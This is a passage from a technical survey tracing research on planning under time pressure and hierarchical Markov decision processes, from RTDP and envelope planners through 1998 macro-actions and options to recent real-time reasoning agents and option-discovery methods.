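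RTDP beat both uses of policy iteration but did worse than the other planners as worlds grew, and it handled traps badly. A simulated robot gets stuck in a trap just as a real one does, and each simulated step there lowers the trap's estimated value by only about one, so RTDP needs on the order of a hundred such steps to learn that a trap carries a penalty of a hundred. Policy iteration finds the same figure by solving the equations once. Oddly, RTDP improved when actions became very unreliable. The group guessed that the noise scattered the simulated journeys over the whole world early on, which helps when there are many traps to discover.

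The other two methods in the comparison were deliberately simple. Replan finds a path to the goal and follows it. If the robot slips off the path, its reflexes take over until the program has found a new one. Recover instead plans a way back to the old path, which usually takes less computation but may make the route a few steps longer.

Both methods did better than the group expected. This weakens one of the group's original arguments, that replanning is often too slow for time-critical work. Replanning was quick here because the path search worked well and the robot could nearly always reverse a recent move. The two methods fell behind as actions became less reliable and errors more serious. Their search accounts for how likely the robot is to leave the path, but not for what happens to it afterwards.

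The envelope planner performed best in most cases, and its lead grew as the worlds became harder. It was more sensitive to traps and time pressure than to size or noise. The pruning rule may have contributed to its sensitivity to traps, though the group did not test this.

Dearden and Boutilier's *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains* (1994) combines planning and action without an envelope. Their program searches a fixed number of steps ahead, uses a heuristic to estimate the value of the states at that limit, takes the best first action and then searches again. Acting early makes the search smaller. If each of five actions has three possible outcomes, a three-step search covers 15³ = 3,375 sequences. Once the robot has acted and observed the outcome, the program can ignore the other two. Dearden and Boutilier found policies close to the optimum with less computation than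 other approaches, although the method requires a good heuristic.

### From robots to airport gates

Policy iteration compares every action in every state, which is practical for a robot with five actions. At an airport, however, each action assigns all the planes to gates, and ten planes can occupy ten gates in more than 3.6 million ways. In *Time-Critical Scheduling in Stochastic Domains*, Greenwald and Dean (1994) extended the Brown planner to such problems, where policy iteration is too slow even inside a small envelope. They replaced policy iteration with rules from operations research that schedule the bottleneck first.

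Airports also have no final goal, since planes keep arriving. A longer report, *Deliberation Scheduling for Time-Critical Scheduling in Stochastic Domains* (Greenwald and Dean, 1994), therefore describes scheduling computation at two levels. The upper level splits the problem into successive periods and gives each a share of computing time. The lower level divides each period's share among the phases of solving its problem. The program uses random simulation to find the states worth planning for.

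### Plans that expire

In the Brown model, delay makes a robot take extra steps, but delay can also remove an option completely. *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) describes a traveller who could reach the airport by taxi or by bus. Working out the details of the bus plan is pointless if the bus leaves before the plan is ready. If two unfinished plans each need five more minutes of computation and both expire in six, the planner should spend all its time on one of them, because splitting the time equally would finish neither.

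Shperberg and colleagues modelled several computations that search for a plan and share one processor. Each has a probability of finding a plan, a distribution over how long it will take and a distribution over its deadline. The aim is to maximise the probability that at least one finds a plan before its deadline. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, even when the deadlines are known.

They also showed that a fixed timetable may not be the best answer when deadlines are uncertain. In their example, the timetable starts with computation 1, which takes one or two units of time and succeeds half the time. If it fails, there is time for computation 2, which takes two units and also succeeds half the time, so the timetable succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Computation 3 succeeds with probability 0.6 but takes three units, so it fits only if computation 1 fails after a single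 unit, which happens with probability 0.05. Switching to computation 3 only in that case raises the total to 0.755.

The problem becomes easy again when deadlines are known and returns diminish. The probability that every computation fails is the product of the individual failure probabilities, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The planner can then fill in its timetable backwards, as in Dean and Boddy's work. Shperberg and colleagues cite that work as a direct basis for their own, and the 1995 Brown paper as related research on planning under time constraints.

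### Agents whose reasoning takes real time

Planning under time constraints has become relevant again with language models and game-playing programs, because many of them do better when they compute for longer. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes an environment that advances at fixed intervals. If the agent hasn't finished reasoning by the end of an interval, the environment applies a null action, much like a Brown University robot whose reflex is to stand still. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) compares agents that must answer within each interval with agents that reason over several intervals and then carry out a plan. A third design, AgileThinker, can act before it finishes reasoning.

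The closest modern counterpart to recurrent deliberation is in *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026), which cites Dean and Boddy's 1988 paper but not the Brown planner. In its version of Pac-Man, a neural network that responds in about two milliseconds controls the character while a slower program searches possible continuations. A second small network, the gate, sets the length of each search at one to four frames of the game. The search simulates the moves the fast network will make in the meantime, so its result suits the position the game will have reached when the search ends.

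The gate beat the best fixed search time in all five games. It scored 2,370 against 2,149 in Pac-Man, 45.6 against 27.6 in Tetris and 16.54 against 14.91 in Snake. The other two were timed versions of the board games Hex and Go. In Pac-Man it reacted at once when a ghost was close and searched longest when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris it searched longer on crowded boards, where a bad placement does more harm. Muppidi and colleagues also ran the game on one processor and the search on another, without retraining. At nine frames per second, the scores stayed close to those in simulation.

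The gate also avoids the problem of valuing a policy that will soon change. It learns the value of each state from complete games in which it keeps making these decisions, so the value includes the benefit of planning again later. The Brown group, by contrast, built its table on the assumption that the planner would stop after one more strategy. The gate requires a lot of training and, in this version, a perfect simulator of the game.

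Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, studied what happens when an agent learns in an environment that pauses while it thinks. In their simplest test, the agent has a task with a deadline and chooses one of five ways of thinking, and the more accurate ones are slower. They trained one agent with thinking time counted and another with thinking treated as instantaneous, then tested both with thinking time counted. The agent trained with instantaneous thinking chose the slowest method in 93.6% of cases, missed 79.0% of its deadlines and succeeded 16.1% of the time. The other agent missed no deadlines and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Some loss was expected, since slow thinking had no consequences in the first agent's training, but the loss is large.

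Another test gave a language model a long writing task while urgent emails arrived. When the model could read them only after finishing the task, 59.8% of the emails missed their deadlines. Checking at regular intervals cut this to 42.6%. Letting each email interrupt the work cut it to 31.5% and barely lowered the score on the main task (0.984 instead of 1.000). In a cooking test with several dishes, 93.6% of the critical dishes succeeded when interruptions were allowed. A simple built-in reflex that dealt with the kitchen first achieved 91.3%, so most of the benefit came from reacting promptly and little from the model's choice of what to do.

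Li and colleagues also trained a language model to keep its reasoning on mathematics problems within a stated limit. With a limit of 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time), it answered correctly within the limit 73.3% of the time, using 421 tokens on average. A version trained only to be correct, with a cap of 8,000 tokens during training, did so 28.4% of the time and used 1,892 tokens on average. Ignoring the limit, the two were almost equally accurate, at 76.5% and 78.6%.

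## 1998: preparing reusable pieces of policy

A robot that delivers mail in one building has many tasks that differ only in the destination. The envelope planner works out a new policy for each, even though the best way out of a room hardly changes from one trip to the next. In *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions*, Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues (1998) proposed preparing such pieces of policy in advance and combining them when a task arrives.

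### How extra actions can slow planning

Doina Precup, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh had already found a way to add prepared pieces of policy, or macro-actions, to an MDP as though they were ordinary actions. They planned with value iteration, which starts with a guess at the value of every state and improves it in repeated passes. Each pass gives a state the value of whichever action looks best according to the old guess:

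V_new(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + β Σ Pr(s, a, s′) V_old(s′)]

Here β is the discount factor, written as γ in the earlier papers. Information about the goal travels back by one action per pass, so it takes about fifty passes to reach a state fifty actions away. With a macro-action that crosses a whole room, the information crosses the room in one pass.

Hauskrecht and colleagues objected that this keeps every state, so it does not make a large state space smaller. Each pass also takes longer because there are more actions to compare, and the number of passes may not fall.

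Suppose that each move has a reward of −1, β is 0.99 and a macro-action leads to a goal ten moves away. If every state starts with a value of 0, which is too optimistic, a single move appears to be worth −1 and the macro-action about −9.6. Value iteration keeps the higher figure, so the macro-action has no effect. If every state except the goal starts at −100, the worst possible value, a single move appears to be worth −100. The macro-action again gives −9.6, which is now the higher figure and also the correct value.

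In a longer account, *Decision-theoretic Planning with Temporally Abstract Actions*, Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues proved in general that adding macro-actions never reduces the number of passes the values need to converge when the initial values are optimistic, and never increases it when they are pessimistic.

### Reducing a building to its doorways

The 1998 alternative drops the ordinary actions and keeps only the states where the robot has to choose a macro-action. For example, if four rooms of 25 squares each are arranged two by two, with a doorway between each pair of neighbours, the full MDP has 100 states. If each room is a region, the peripheral states are the squares on either side of each doorway, because the robot enters a region through them. The four doorways give eight peripheral states.

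A macro-action is a policy for one region that runs until the robot leaves it. Each room might have one macro-action for each of its two doors. The abstract MDP's only states are the eight peripheral states, and its only actions are the macro-actions.

Macro-actions take varying amounts of time, and the planner has to account for this. Following Precup, Sutton and Singh, the group used a discounted transition model, which gives the probability of leaving by each exit, reduced according to the delay:

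T(s, π, s′) = Σ βᵗ⁻¹ Pr(the robot leaves at step t and arrives in s′)

The sum is over all possible times t. A matching reward model gives the expected discounted reward collected on the way. Suppose β is 0.95 and a macro-action takes the robot out of the north door in five steps with probability 0.9, or out of the east door in eight steps with probability 0.1. The transition model's entries are 0.9 × 0.95⁴ = 0.73 and 0.1 × 0.95⁷ = 0.07. They add up to 0.80 instead of 1 because they include the discount for delay. Value iteration can then treat the macro-action as a single step.

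Hauskrecht and colleagues built on earlier work by Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin on dividing an MDP into regions. They described the abstract MDP as closely related to a "landmark" method that Kaelbling published in 1993, and noted that Ronald Parr had independently studied similar models.

Preparing the macro-actions takes a lot of computation. For each one, the program solves one set of linear equations for the rewards and another for each exit. For a room with 25 squares and two exits, that is up to 3 × 25³, or about 47,000 operations per macro-action. Three macro-actions in each of the four rooms would need about 560,000 operations, not counting the work of finding their policies. One round of policy iteration on all 100 states takes up to 1,000,000 operations. The group therefore recommended the method mainly for agents that can prepare in advance or reuse the results.

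### The price of commitment

The abstract MDP is smaller because the robot makes fewer decisions. Once the robot has chosen a macro-action, it follows that macro-action until it leaves the region. For example, if a room's north and east doors are equally good and the robot sets off for the north door, it will still head there even if a slip carries it right beside the east door.

How much this costs depends on the macro-actions available. To make one, the program assigns a value to each exit of a region and solves the small MDP inside. A high value on one door produces a policy that makes for that door, while equal values send the robot to whichever is easier to reach. If every assigned value is within ε of the exit's true value, one macro-action per region is enough, and the best policy in the abstract MDP loses at most

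2εβ / (1 − β)

compared with the optimal policy for the full problem. With β = 0.95 and ε = 1, this is 38. That is no guarantee at all if each step costs 1, since every value then lies between −20 and 0.

A tighter version of the limit applies when every macro-action lasts at least τ steps, because the robot then passes through fewer exits and the errors affect it less often. This version replaces β with β^τ in both places. With τ = 10, the limit falls to about 3. But where actions can fail, a robot that has just come through a doorway may slip straight back, and then τ is only 1. The longer account avoids this problem by using each macro-action's overall discount, such as the 0.80 in the example above, instead of its shortest possible duration.

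The planner is still trying to find the true exit values, so one solution is to try all combinations of values at regular intervals. If values range from −20 to 0, a spacing of 2 guarantees that some combination is within 1 of the true value at every exit. That takes about 10 values per exit, which means 100 combinations for a room with two exits and 10,000 for a room with four. Many combinations produce the same policy, and knowing that two exits are equally good reduces the number, but it still grows exponentially with the number of exits.

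Hauskrecht and colleagues used a rule that needed less computation in their experiments. For each exit, the program makes one macro-action by giving that exit a high value and all the others a low one. It makes one more for staying in the region by giving every exit a low value. A room with four exits then needs five macro-actions, but these are not guaranteed to include a good one. For example, none of them leads to whichever exit is nearest.

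They tested the rule on a maze with 121 squares and 11 rooms, where moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. A pass of value iteration took 0.045 seconds on the original MDP, 0.12 seconds with the macro-actions added and 0.019 seconds on the abstract MDP. Adding macro-actions still sped up convergence from a pessimistic start, because it took fewer passes, but slowed it from an optimistic start. The abstract MDP quickly produced nearly optimal policies. These times do not include preparation.

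### When the goal moves

If the goal moves to another square in room 3, the macro-actions for room 3 are out of date, but those for the other rooms are still valid. The hybrid MDP therefore restores all the squares and ordinary actions of room 3 and keeps the rest of the building in abstract form. In the four-room example, it has the eight peripheral states plus the 23 other squares of room 3, or 31 states instead of 100. It represents the other 69 states by what the macro-actions can achieve there, whereas an envelope of the same size would replace them with a single guess at the value of OUT.

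The group compared the two approaches on three mazes, with 25 randomly chosen new goals in each. Both started value iteration from the solution to the old problem.

| Maze | Preparation (seconds) | Time per task, full MDP | Time per task, hybrid MDP | Average cost, full MDP | Average cost, hybrid MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 squares, 4 rooms | 5.52 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 5.96 | 6.01 |
| 66 squares, 7 rooms | 12.62 | 2.61 | 2.04 | 8.55 | 9.73 |
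| 121 squares, 11 rooms | 24.47 | 5.94 | 4.89 | 9.96 | 10.72 |

In the smallest maze, the hybrid MDP saves 0.26 seconds per task. Preparation takes 5.52 seconds, and recovering that time requires 5.52 / 0.26 = 21.2 tasks, so the method saves time overall from the 22nd task. The same calculation gives 23 tasks for the middle maze and 24 for the largest. Over the 25 tasks in the test, the total saving after counting preparation was only 1% to 3%. For a robot that prepares overnight, preparation time matters less than the time per task.

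Hauskrecht and colleagues concluded that larger problems benefit more. The time saved per task does rise with problem size, from 0.26 to 0.57 to 1.05 seconds, but as a share of the time taken it is 21%, 22% and 18%. The hybrid policies also have costs about 1%, 14% and 8% higher than those of the policies for the full MDP. The group attributed the higher costs in larger mazes to longer distances, but longer distances affect both methods and don't explain the gap between them.

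The group also found it promising that the break-even point rose slowly as the mazes roughly doubled in size. Three mazes are little evidence for that trend, and the largest had 121 states, compared with 15,800 in the largest world of the 1995 tests.

### Options and the freedom to change course

Sutton, Precup and Singh generalized their own approach in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999), which defined an option as a policy together with a set of states where it may start and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. A 1998 macro-action is an option that can start anywhere in its region and stops when the agent leaves it. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes options as the most widely used formalism for actions that extend over time.

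Sutton and colleagues' main planning example also has four rooms, with two options in each room that lead to its two doorways. When the goal was a doorway, two passes of value iteration found an optimal policy for the whole building. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway options could not reach it reliably, so planning also required the ordinary actions. With both, the values were nearly correct everywhere by the fourth pass. Without the options, only states within three steps of the goal would have had informative values by then. Sutton and colleagues acknowledged Hauskrecht and colleagues' finding that options can also slow value iteration.

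Sutton and colleagues also let the agent leave an option before it ended. At each step, the agent compares the value of continuing with its present option against the value of switching to another, and takes the better one. They proved that this never gives a worse result than following every option to its end. In one test, a robot crossed an open space using options that led to seven landmarks. It took 600 steps if it visited each landmark on its route, and 474 if it could switch early and cut the corners. The shortest route took 425. Switching required very little additional computation. Sutton and colleagues noted that Kaelbling may have been the first to demonstrate this effect in an experiment.

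Hauskrecht and colleagues independently proposed the same remedy in their longer account. They also proposed a second, which solves each room again using the exit values from the abstract MDP. On the 121-square maze, solving the rooms again gave the optimal policy, while switching gave a policy that differed from the optimal one in a few states. With either remedy, the planner can use macro-actions to find good values quickly without making the robot follow them to the end.

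### Fewer macro-actions

Kaelbling later looked for ways to reduce the number of macro-actions. Lane and Kaelbling (2001), in *Toward Hierarchical Decomposition for Planning in Uncertain Environments*, considered a delivery robot with a fixed list of possible destinations whose importance changes from day to day. Their program prepares one macro-action for each destination and one for each exit of a region, so the number no longer grows exponentially. Once the day's rewards are known, the program multiplies the values of each macro-action by the reward at its destination. In each state, the robot then takes the action from the macro-action with the highest value. To pass information between regions, the program assumes that travel distances are fixed and finds shortest paths.

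This method doesn't guarantee near-optimal behaviour, so Lane and Kaelbling measured the loss. For each maze, they took the largest gap in any state between their policy's value and the optimal value, as a percentage of the highest value possible. The gap averaged 1.4% over 864 mazes with up to 900 states and no division into regions. In 360 larger mazes that they split into two regions, it averaged 0.4%, compared with 0.03% for the same mazes left whole. Losses were greatest when destinations were close together, because the robot heads for one without considering whether it could visit both. The method also can't handle penalties, since moving directly away from a penalty is rarely a good plan when there are goals to reach. The experiments tested only the quality of the policies, and Lane and Kaelbling used a mathematical analysis to argue that the method was fast.

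The 1998 method had to be used on more than twenty tasks to make up for its preparation time. In the master's thesis *Fast Approximate Hierarchical Solution of MDPs*, Barry (2009) aimed for something harder, which was to divide up a problem and solve it in less time than solving the original once. Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez supervised the thesis, and the three published a version for very large problems two years later.

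Barry, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2011) presented that program in *DetH*. It forms its own regions by working backwards from the goal and grouping states that can reach the groups it already has. It then plans a route through the regions as though every move between them were certain to succeed, estimating the cost of a move by dividing the cost of one attempt by the probability of success. After choosing the route, it works out a policy inside each region, with the next region on the route as the goal. Each region therefore needs one policy instead of one for every exit.

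Barry and colleagues compared DetH* with SPUDD, an exact method that saves work by grouping states with equal values. The table gives results for four of their problems, using the faster of two settings. Values closer to zero are better.

| Problem | SPUDD time (seconds) | SPUDD value | DetH* time (seconds) | DetH* value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 41.3 | −17.2 | 7.9 | −18.5 |
| Lift with 12 passengers | 923.3 | −24.9 | 95.0 | −25.7 |
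| Collecting 60 rubbish bags | 37.4 | −22.3 | 2.7 | −24.4 |
| Small surveillance task | 18.9 | −7.2 | 1.9 | −10.0 |

DetH* was faster in every problem, but its policies were worse, by a large margin in the surveillance task. In some cases it also did badly against the simpler shortcut of stopping SPUDD early. SPUDD ran out of memory in a surveillance problem with up to 540 million states, but stopping it after four passes gave a policy worth −5.6 in 2.7 seconds, while DetH* took 217 seconds to find one worth −8.4. Barry and colleagues had picked that stopping point with hindsight, though, and pointed out that there is no general way to know it in advance. In the largest surveillance problem, only DetH* produced a policy.

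### Choosing regions and options automatically

Hauskrecht and colleagues divided their mazes into regions by hand and did not settle how a program should do it. Large regions often have fewer peripheral states, which makes the abstract MDP smaller, and a change is more likely to affect only one region. Small regions make new macro-actions quicker to prepare and keep the hybrid MDP small when a region has to be reopened.

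Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) later studied much the same question for options in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*. They looked for the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of passes, and proved that this problem is NP-hard even when actions never fail. Their approximation algorithms take more computation than solving the MDP itself, so these are mainly useful for judging the sets of options that quicker methods produce.

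Counting passes also leaves out how much work each pass takes. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) points out that this work is proportional to the average number of options available in a state. This is why the time per pass rose from 0.045 to 0.12 seconds in the 1998 maze. The 2022 paper therefore proposes looking for options that lead to high rewards while giving the agent few choices along the way.

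In their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues ask whether the benefits of a hierarchy outweigh the effort of finding it, and over how long a period. They report that a suitable hierarchy can make planning more efficient, but a poorly matched one can slow learning or lead to worse policies. They write that it is still unclear what makes a hierarchy good or which problems it helps with.

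The 1998 group cared most about agents with many different goals. *Discovering Options That Minimize Average Planning Time* (Ivanov, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2025) addresses this case by choosing options that shorten the distances between states throughout the MDP, so that they help whatever the goal turns out to be. The method builds on the k-medians problem, which is to place a fixed number of centres so as to minimise the average distance from each point to its nearest centre. There is a limit on how far the chosen options can fall short of the best set. In tests on four discrete and two continuous problems, the method outperformed other leading methods for finding options, and a variant finds them faster.
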